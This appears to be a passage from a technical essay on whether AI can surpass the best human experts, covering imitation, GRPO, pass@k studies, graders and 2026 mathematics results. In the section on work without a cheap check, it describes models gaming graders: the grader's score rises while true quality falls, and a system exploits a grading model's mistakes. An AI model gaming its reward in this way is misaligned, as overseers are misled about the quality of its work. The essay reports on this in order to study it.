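Combining knowledge can produce answers that no individual has. Suppose one person knows that three unknown numbers add up to 8, and that the total falls to 4 if the second number changes sign, so the second must be 2. Another person also knows the total is 8, and that it falls to 6 if the third number changes sign, so the third must be 1. Neither can work out the total if the second and third numbers both change sign, but anyone who reads both people's records can calculate that it is $8 - 4 - 2 = 2$.

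Combining facts from different experts is harder for language models than the arithmetic suggests. Abreu and colleagues tested questions that needed two facts from different experts, such as who leads the place where someone was born. A model with a billion weights could recall almost all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Its score rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. It had also needed training on 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert, and it did worse with fewer.

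This could matter a great deal where specialists in two fields have solved different halves of a problem without reading each other's work. It will not help if neither group has solved a necessary part of the problem.

### Copying a person who has help

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to raise the level of what the system copies. In this proposal, set out in Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, a person answers questions with the help of AI assistants, and a model learns to copy the answers that they reach together. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the process repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person who can consult model $M$. Each round trains a new model so that

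$$M_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$$

Suppose that the first model answers as well as a person could in an hour, and that the person spends an hour on each question and consults ten copies of the model. The first combined answer then represents 11 hours of human-level work, the second 111 and the third 1,111. The last figure is over half a working year, although the person never spends more than an hour on a question and every model in the sequence learns only by copying.

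The arithmetic assumes that people can divide the work into separate pieces and that copying introduces no errors. If each of the 1,111 pieces is right 99% of the time and the answer needs all of them, the chance of a correct answer is about one in 70,000, so someone has to catch the mistakes. This may be easier than it sounds, because people can often recognise good work they could not have produced. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. However, the human writers may have been aiming at something different from what the raters wanted. The work is also harder to divide if the problem depends on one idea that nobody would have in an hour.

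In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried a version of the method on algorithmic problems. Their system learned complex behaviour by combining solutions to easier subproblems, with no outside reward. Christiano and Amodei said at the time that they had explored the method only "in a preliminary way". Christiano also warned that in some fields the process might amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with a needless and expensive person added. The method is useful only if the person contributes something an automatic procedure would not.

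### Where copying gives little guidance

Copying therefore sets no strict ceiling, but it is still a poor guide where the best people disagree with the rest. Suppose 5% of specialists correctly recommend a new treatment, while the other 95% recommend the old one. A model that copies all the specialists recommends the new treatment 5% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which helped the chess models, reduces this to 0.3%. Prompting the model for the leading specialists' view may help if the training text identifies them, but both sides of a dispute usually include people with impressive titles.

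Records of how each patient fared would be more useful. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier systems that learned from attempts labelled with their scores. When prompted for a high score, these systems could do better than the best attempt in their training data, but the scores came from outside the behaviour the systems copied.

Copying gives even less guidance on skills that nobody has yet. Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" out of their account of how a model can surpass its sources. Voting doesn't help either, because it can only choose among answers that have been given. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, show how often this limit matters when the votes are a model's own answers. They collected 16 answers per question from each of three open reasoning models on 150 mathematics competition questions. The most common answer was right 78% of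 the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases.

Having the same model reason about the question again rarely changed the result. Running programs the model had written worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree before their answer replaced the original one, the method corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Ma and Zhang did not establish that running the programs caused the improvement. A program can correctly compute the answer to the wrong problem, but its output does not depend on which answer is most popular.

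## Learning from results instead of examples

Premise D3 of the data argument is that nothing affordable can replace expert examples and judgements. Board games are the classic counterexample. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, became stronger than any human player without learning from human games. This was possible because the rules of Go determine who has won. Whether D3 holds for other kinds of work depends largely on how much it costs to find out if the work succeeded.

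### Self-play

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of the game. For each position, its neural network gave a probability $p_a$ to every possible move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the result. The program then used the network to look ahead, trying about 1,600 continuations before it chose a move. This search produced revised probabilities $\pi_a$, which were usually better than the network's first guess because the search had followed the promising moves to see where they led. At the end of the game the rules supplied the result $z$, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the weights to reduce

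$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves the estimate toward the actual result. The second makes the network's first guess more like the conclusion of the search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day. D3 is false in Go, at least, because self-play was an affordable replacement for human examples and judgements.

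Go suits this method unusually well. As with AlphaStar's practice at StarCraft II, a game requires only computing time and has a clear winner. The opponent is also always about as strong as the learner, because it is the same program, so either side might win. Language models mostly lack such an evenly matched opponent.

### Scoring a language model's own attempts

A language model that is solving a mathematics problem has no opponent, so its results have to come from verifiable rewards, such as a comparison with the known answer or a line-by-line check of a formal proof. The most common way to learn from such checks is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

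1. The model writes $G$ separate answers to one problem.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer gets an "advantage", the distance of its reward from the group's average $\bar r$, measured in standard deviations $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

4. Training changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely:

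$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$ to problem $x$. Practical versions also limit how much one update can change that probability.

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If seven succeed, each success gets about +0.38 and the failure gets about −2.65. Rare outcomes therefore have the largest effect, whether they are good or bad.

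Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, including those in mistaken steps on the way to a correct result. Comparing successes with failures partly corrects for this. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show that GRPO strengthens a habit only if it is more common among the successful attempts at a problem than among the failed ones. If a dubious shortcut appears in half of the successes and five-sixths of the failures, GRPO suppresses it, whereas copying the successful answers would reinforce it. In their experiments, a model that copied its own successes improved faster at first but levelled off, and it kept many more invalid steps.

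### How much one attempt can teach

The same formula has a serious weakness when all eight attempts fail, because every advantage is then zero and the problem contributes nothing to that update. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups ($0.99^8$).

Information theory gives a more general version of this point. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it passed or failed provides on average

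$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a 1% success rate it is about 0.08 bits.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with no lesson | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 92% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 43% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 43% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 92% | 0.08 bits |

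Pretraining gives a model far more information per token than learning from results does. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that most of pretraining provides roughly 3 bits per token. An attempt at a hard problem may run to 30,000 tokens and give the model at most one bit, while the same amount of ordinary text would provide about 90,000. Patel's essay *bits per sample* illustrates the difference with the phrase "The sky is". In pretraining, a model that expects the wrong word learns at once that the next word is "blue". If it could only guess and be told it was wrong, it might need around 100,000 guesses, one for each token in its vocabulary.

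Yet reinforcement learning often improves a language model noticeably within ten updates, which pretraining practically never does. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that most of the information in ordinary text has nothing to do with the task at hand, while a pass or a fail contains very little information, but all of it concerns whether the model did the job. So a small number of bits can be enough if pretraining has already brought the model close to the required skill, though not enough to teach it English.

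The developer no longer needs expert solutions but does need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and these can also be scarce. Self-play supplies them automatically, because the opponent improves along with the player. With a fixed collection of problems, the model soon solves the easy ones every time and never solves the hardest, and it learns nothing from either. Sampling more attempts per problem helps somewhat. At a 1% success rate, 69 attempts have an even chance of including at least one success, but at 0.1% it takes 693.

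The way answers are checked also limits which problems a developer can use. If the check compares the model's answer with a known one, somebody must already have solved the problem. A proof checker or a program that times new code doesn't need a known answer, so it can reward a solution that no expert has found. These are the cases where training on results could most plausibly take a system past the best people, provided the system sometimes succeeds.

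### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens them

That proviso led to a long dispute. If reinforcement learning can only make a model's occasional successes more frequent, then the pretraining text still limits what the model can do, and D3 still largely applies.

The best-known evidence for this view came from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after such training using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

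$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Training can raise a model's score on the first attempt while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average score is 5% with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and nearly 100% when at least one of 128 attempts must succeed (pass@128). If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@128 falls to 50%.

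Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell.

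Lucky guesses could have produced some of this, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in one school-level test. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one sound line of reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check used only two problems. Six versions of reinforcement learning gave similar results.

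One method, distillation, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. Distillation trains a model to match another model's outputs, in this case a stronger model's worked solutions. It is a poor substitute at the top of the human range, however, because the best system has no stronger model to learn from.

The results reliably describe the models that Yue and colleagues tested, but those models had received much less training than commercial ones. Sharpening is also more useful than the word suggests. A system that finds the right answer once in 256 tries is nearly useless if nobody can tell which answer is right, but it may be able to do the job if it learns to give that answer on the first try.

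### Longer training and partial credit

The first replies came from researchers who trained for longer. ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) expanded what a model could solve on some tasks where it had started out badly, particularly puzzles in which letters form a picture. But an independent test found only a small effect in mathematics. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collected high-school competition problems that small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Two ProRL models solved nine and eleven of the 115 problems their base model had failed. Another model, whose training encouraged more varied attempts, solved 21 of the 99 its base model had failed. Distilled models solved 59% and 66%, though they started from different base models.

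Even these small numbers may be slightly too high. A model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average will still fail all 1,024 about 37% of the time, so the base model might have solved some of those nine or eleven problems if given another 1,024 attempts.

Stronger evidence for new abilities came from an artificial task. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for a puzzle game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, made no progress. Partial credit for each test passed helped at first, but training stalled after about 100 updates, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. By then, however, the model was close enough to a solution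 to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. After the switch back to that reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

So a model that fails all 128 attempts at a task may still be able to learn the skill. But partial credit was essential, and it is unusually easy to give in programming. In the same study, training transferred well to harder versions of familiar tasks but much less well to cases that needed a different kind of solution.

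### The evidence from 2026

Several experiments in 2026 tested what a model needs before training on results can add anything, a question researchers had already studied in 2025. Abdulsalam and colleagues built a small artificial language in which they could inspect every step. The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter using rules such as one that turns "dff" into "b". In pretraining, it saw only individual steps, in random sequences. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded the permitted answer length, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several steps.

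The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had first become reliable at single steps, then combined them into valid shortcuts and reused these on new problems, much as mathematicians reuse a lemma. A repeat of the experiment used a general language model and logic circuits. With 16 attempts per circuit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, while the same model before this training rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied one kind of shortcut that training had never required in seven out of nine cases.

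This is good evidence that training on results can build procedures, although part of the difficulty came from the limit on length. The starting model could already do the steps but had no way to write them briefly enough. The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data. They hardly developed when the data contained the same share of simplifying steps but seldom several in a row.

An even simpler experiment shows how sharp the threshold can be. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved a problem that mixed the two, even in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then failed to improve two of the models. The third went from zero to about 48% because, according to the training records, it had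 happened to solve six of the 2,000 training problems at least once. For one of the other two models, 100 examples of mixed sequences raised the initial success rate to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

A few examples can do the same for real mathematics. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) estimated the limit of each model's ability by counting how many attempts it needed to solve each problem. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then continued with ordinary GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

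This may be the most useful result of the group for the data argument. If 60 worked solutions can enable a model to solve a new class of problems, a field with very few experts might still supply enough examples, because the model produces the rest of its practice itself. Nobody has yet shown that this works when the examples are about as hard to find as the skill itself.

Sharpening remains the main effect in many ordinary cases. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model from before training solved every one when given 64 attempts. But a model that seemed to have stopped improving rose from 30% to 41% accuracy with longer training.

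The two sides now look less opposed than they did in 2025. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a proposed reconciliation in which reinforcement learning adds abilities when problems are difficult but within reach, and otherwise mostly sharpens existing ones. This fits these experiments well, though they all used fairly small models. By late 2026, much larger systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, which is hard to explain if training only recovers what people have already written. Human writing therefore seems unlikely to cap what models can do where answers are easy to check. Progress there depends on having problems that get harder in small enough steps.

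### Work without a cheap check

Much expert work can't be checked automatically, as a proof or a program can. Examples include planning a business strategy, writing a novel, managing a team and choosing a research question. Developers have four substitutes for automatic checks, and each can fail in a different way.

A rubric divides a judgement into smaller ones. Someone writes a list of criteria for a task, gives each a weight $w_j$, and a grader decides whether the answer meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). The reward is then

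$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For medical advice, the criteria might include asking about other medicines and saying when to go to hospital. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used this method with GRPO to train a 7-billion-weight model on medical and scientific questions. Another model wrote the rubrics, guided by reference answers. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the best version scored roughly 30% higher than a model whose grader gave each answer only an overall mark.

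That is a substantial improvement, and it shows that training can work without a single correct answer. But HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model grader, so the result is better evidence of meeting doctors' criteria than of improving patients' health. A rubric also gives credit only for what its author thought of. If a strategist has an idea that the best consultants would have missed, a rubric written by those consultants will give no credit for it.

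The second substitute is a model grader that judges the whole answer. It is cheap enough to use millions of times, which also gives the system being trained millions of chances to find its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by treating one large grader as the truth and training smaller graders to imitate it. When they optimised a model against a small grader, the small grader's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it roughly followed

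$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the grader. The formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance, all the improvement has gone. Larger graders delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

A grader can also fail without being tricked, simply because excellent work is rare. Suppose that 1% of a system's research proposals are outstanding. A grader recognises 90% of these but wrongly approves 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the proposals it rewards are outstanding:

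$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

Most of the reward therefore goes to proposals that merely look good to the grader. The problem gets worse if the system being trained knows the field better than the grader, since its best proposals may be the ones the grader doesn't understand.

Human experts are harder to fool, but training requires a lot of their time. Sun and colleagues scored 768 attempts per update, and their model needed about 550 updates before its breakthrough, or about 422,000 attempts for one family of puzzles. If an expert spent 15 minutes on each attempt, at $100 an hour, the grading would cost $10.6 million and take 53 working years. Developers avoid most of this work by training a grading model on a smaller number of expert ratings, but the system being trained can then exploit the grading model's mistakes.

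The fourth option is to wait and see what happens, which already works where results arrive quickly and in large numbers. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a program that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developers can collect new results and release an updated model in about two hours. One such update made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. The ride company Lyft also used the outcomes of real journeys to train its system for matching drivers with passengers, which brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

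Accepted code suggestions are still not necessarily good ones, since their faults may only appear a year later. For the largest decisions, results are also few and noisy. Suppose a better strategy raises a company's chance of success from 50% to 55%. A researcher would need several years and almost 1,600 companies following each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard.

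People seem to manage with much less. As Patel points out in *bits per sample*, an experienced entrepreneur has learned very little from the mere fact that her last company failed. Most of what she knows comes from what she noticed along the way. A training method could also use more of what happens during an attempt. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) had a second model read whole attempts, including error messages, and write improved instructions for the model in training. Combined with ordinary reinforcement learning, this matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning alone with a third as many updates on two tasks and about 70% as many on a set of mathematics problems. It also did better on a task scored by rubric. Written feedback thus gets more out of each attempt, although the second model will write bad instructions if it misidentifies why a strategy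 failed.

For this sort of work, D3 remains fairly plausible. The substitutes teach models something and may be good enough to bring them to the level of a competent professional. It is much less clear that they can identify the rare work that surpasses the best expert, because the grader's errors matter most there.

### The supply of training environments

A training environment is a task and everything a system needs to attempt it and get a score, such as files, software tools and a checker. A realistic one might contain a copy of a company's accounts, a request from a manager, and a program that tests whether the final report is correct. Some companies now specialize in building these environments. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

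This approach costs much less than expert grading. If an expert spends 40 hours building an environment at $100 an hour, it costs $4,000, or 40 cents per attempt over 10,000 attempts. A 15-minute expert review of each attempt would cost $25. Computing costs extra, and for long tasks it may be the larger expense.

Some problems take almost no effort to produce. Sun and colleagues expanded five to seven programming tasks into families of about 500 by having a model change the story around each problem while keeping the method of solution. For database questions, they ran a query first and then wrote the question it answers. This provides a lot of practice at one skill but does not by itself teach a harder one. The 500 problems also all stop being useful at about the same time, once the model can solve them reliably.

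Difficult problems with dependable checks take more effort to collect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues began with 53,682 mathematics problems and ended with 181, after removing ambiguous or easy ones and sampling randomly to keep the cost down. The work took over 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They also found seven common faults in automatic checkers. Some checkers read only one number when the correct answer was "5 or 13", and others rejected a correct set of numbers because it was in a different order. These questions had short final answers, and a checker for a company's annual accounts can fail in many more ways.

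A separate problem is coverage, since every environment requires someone to decide that its skill is worth practising. Patel complains that developers have to train in skills one by one. Demand for environments is likely to be highest for tasks that many companies share, so the particular requirements of one laboratory or one court may never justify building one.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

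Silver and Sutton think the solution is to rely less on environments that people design and more on the world itself. They expect future systems to act over months or years rather than in short exchanges, to use computers and laboratory equipment directly, and to learn from measurable consequences. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. A proof checker then made it possible for the system to generate about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

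Silver and Sutton distinguish between judging an action before anyone knows its effects and judging it by what followed. An expert who reads a cake recipe and gives it a low mark is judging it before the effects are known. Someone who eats the cake can report whether it was good, and Silver and Sutton count that report as experience even though it comes from a person. This answers part of the complaint that human judgement limits AI systems, because a taster doesn't need to know how to invent the recipe.

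For open-ended goals, they propose that the system learn which measurements to pursue. If a user wants to become fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then says whether the results are satisfactory, and the system adjusts the combination. This is a sensible way to correct a badly chosen target, but the correction can't happen until the user recognises the problem. Someone who is pleased with a financial plan may not discover its main flaw until the next recession.

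Feedback also comes more slowly in the physical world than in a board game. Simulations can speed up learning, and in robotics they have cut the real attempts needed to learn grasping from 580,000 to 5,000. But Behdin and colleagues note that skills learned in simulation often fail on real robots, because friction, wear and lighting differ from what the designers assumed. No comparably accurate simulation exists for a market or a government. Running many copies of a system and pooling their results can make up for slow feedback in customer service or routine medical care, where thousands of similar cases are under way at once. It helps much less with a ten-year research programme that only one laboratory is pursuing.

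## What has happened at the top of the human range

If a shortage of expert data is holding AI back, progress should be fast up to expert level, and the same amount of time or computing should then bring much smaller gains. Every skill has a limit, such as perfect play in chess, so the shortage is a good explanation for a slowdown only if progress slows at about the level of the experts.

The simplest test for a plateau at the level of the best humans compares progress just below that level with progress just above it. If a system took two years to gain the last 300 points below that level and eight years to gain the next 300, that is a plateau. This test needs a scale that continues past the human level, and most exams don't have one.

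An exam with a maximum score can make steady progress look like a plateau. Suppose that a system of ability $s$ answers a question of difficulty $q$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-q)}}$$

and that $s$ starts level with $q$ and rises by one unit a year. The system's yearly scores are then 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, although ability grew by the same amount every year. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse, because a perfect system would lose marks for them. If the score measures agreement with experts, a system that is better than the experts can even score lower than one that copies them.

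### Chess and Go

Chess ratings have no maximum, and the record covers more than fifty years. The 1997 and 2006 ratings below are inferred from the match scores.

| Year | Program | Milestone | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | Played in human tournaments | 1,450 |
| 1983 | Belle | Reached US master level | 2,250 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Had beaten a grandmaster | 2,550 |
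| 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ | 2,850 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, on an ordinary computer | Beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 | 2,870 |
| 2020 | Stockfish | Far stronger than any person | over 3,500 |

Chess programs took 30 years to get from club player to champion, gaining about 47 rating points a year. In the last part of that period, from 1989 to 1997, they gained just under 40 a year, but Deep Blue's rating comes from only six games. From 2006 to 2020, programs on ordinary computers gained about 45 points a year, when they were already stronger than the human champion. Ratings from games between programs are only roughly comparable with human ratings, but a large slowdown at the human level would still be visible.

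Early Go programs were so weak that people measured them by the head start they needed. In 1998 a strong amateur beat a leading program after giving it 29 extra stones. By 2008 a program could beat a professional with nine extra stones, and by 2013 with four. AlphaGo needed none when it beat the professional Fan Hui in October 2015. DeepMind rated that version 3,144 on its own scale. The version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 reached 3,739, the one that won 60 online games against top players around the start of 2017 reached 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 in October 2017. The program gained nearly 600 points in the five months before it beat Lee and over 1,100 in the next ten months. Progress slowed only after the program was more than 1,000 points above the best human players.

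These games test only part of the data argument. Deep Blue relied mainly on searching through huge numbers of positions, and AlphaGo Zero used no human games, so neither depended on expert examples. Both systems show that the top of the human range isn't a natural barrier.

### How far the best people are from perfect play

AI has more room to improve beyond the human range if the best people are far from perfect. Gavin Leech's *A ceiling for human expertise* argues that they are, using Go as evidence. In positions from professional games, the first choice of AlphaGo Zero's network matched the professional's move only about half the time. The program is far stronger than any professional, so Leech concludes that professionals choose an inferior move at least half the time. Go has simple rules and quick, objective feedback, which should make it unusually easy for people to master. Leech therefore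 expects experts in more complex fields to make at least as many poor decisions.

The conclusion about professionals doesn't follow, because many positions have several equally good moves. An earlier DeepMind network, trained to predict strong players' moves, got only 57% of them right, so much of the disagreement must come from ordinary variation in how people play. Leech also concedes that he was wrong to treat a game as a set of independent moves.

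Handicaps are a better measure of the programs' advantage. By 2018 the best Go programs could beat leading professionals who had a two-stone head start, which is about the gap between amateurs two ranks apart. That advantage is clear, but smaller than "wrong half the time" suggests. But in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

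In draughts, the best human players were already close to perfect. Marion Tinsley, a world champion, lost fewer than ten games in over forty years, and in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Even with unlimited data, a program could not do much better than Tinsley, so its results would level off near the top of the human range.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have no ratings, but they have many famous problems that the best of them have failed to solve. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, but notes that olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.

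AI models began settling open problems within a year. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 proposal about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July the AI model Fable had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that a particular test guarantees that one polynomial transformation can be reversed by another. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more refutations from late July, one of a 30-year-old conjecture and one of a 153-year-old conjecture. On August 1 OpenAI published ten further results. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing at its commercial prices.

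Only 21% of the results that OpenAI released on October 6 were counterexamples, although the early refutations had suggested that AI might be good mainly at finding them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems, selected from about 4,000 that the company had given its model. The papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

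The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have a real part of exactly ½. It determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One of the October papers proved that no zero has a real part above ⅞, where mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin sliver. Tim Santens, whose reaction appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

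A person and an AI system produced the Riemann proof together. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts the months of expert guidance from Alpöge with the October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do by itself. But the Riemann proof shows how little an automatic checker depends on human judges. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein offers a 265-page guide for human readers that still leaves thirteen necessary steps unproved. A training signal that required experts to follow the whole argument could not yet have rewarded this proof.

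Individual successes don't show how fast mathematics is advancing, and that rate is hard to measure. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded in August that mathematics had probably sped up but that the value of the extra work was hard to quantify. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, but the number of papers doesn't measure their importance. Lists of open problems can also mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these years earlier and the list hadn't been updated.

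*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best count so far. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any single year of that period was four, so the new annual rate is at least 16 times the previous record. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

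Mentions measure how much mathematicians care about a problem, which is only loosely related to its difficulty. The list also has a maximum score, and the 68 remaining problems are probably harder on average than the 32 already solved, so a lower count in 2027 would not by itself show that AI's mathematical ability had levelled off.

Models still fail often. They solved or partly solved only about 9% of the problems that OpenAI gave them. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems between them passed seven of ten problems in another test, which 30 mathematicians graded. But failing on an open problem doesn't show that a system is below the human level, because the best people have failed on it too.

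AI progress in mathematics has not plateaued over time. In 2021 AI systems struggled with simple school word problems. They took about four years to match the best school students, and just over a year more to solve problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. Progress per unit of computing is harder to judge, because developers spent much more on training over the same period.

### Choosing which experiment to run

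A proof checker can check whether an argument is valid, but it can't judge which idea is worth trying next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of judgement in AI research with eight open-ended tasks, such as finding better ways to train or fine-tune a model. The system being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries it out and reports the result. The system then decides what to try next, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours on a single specialised chip.

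Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

$$\frac{\text{computing the expert needed to reach a given score}}{\text{computing the model needed to reach it}}$$

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a certain score divided by the time the model took, where that score is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finished after 40 hours with a score the model had reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. For Claude Opus 5.5 it was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

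The multiplier had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that, so progress sped up as models approached and passed the experts. The quality of the final result doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models' speed at reaching an expert's result has therefore improved much faster than their ability to go beyond it, but progress on neither measure slowed at the expert level.

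These results bear on judgement because the system has to guess which experiment will be useful, and then decide whether an improvement is real or due to chance. The test scores those decisions by their consequences, so a good choice gets credit even if most experts would have disagreed with it. However, someone else has already chosen the research problem, so Jaffe and Sherburn did not test that part of a researcher's judgement.

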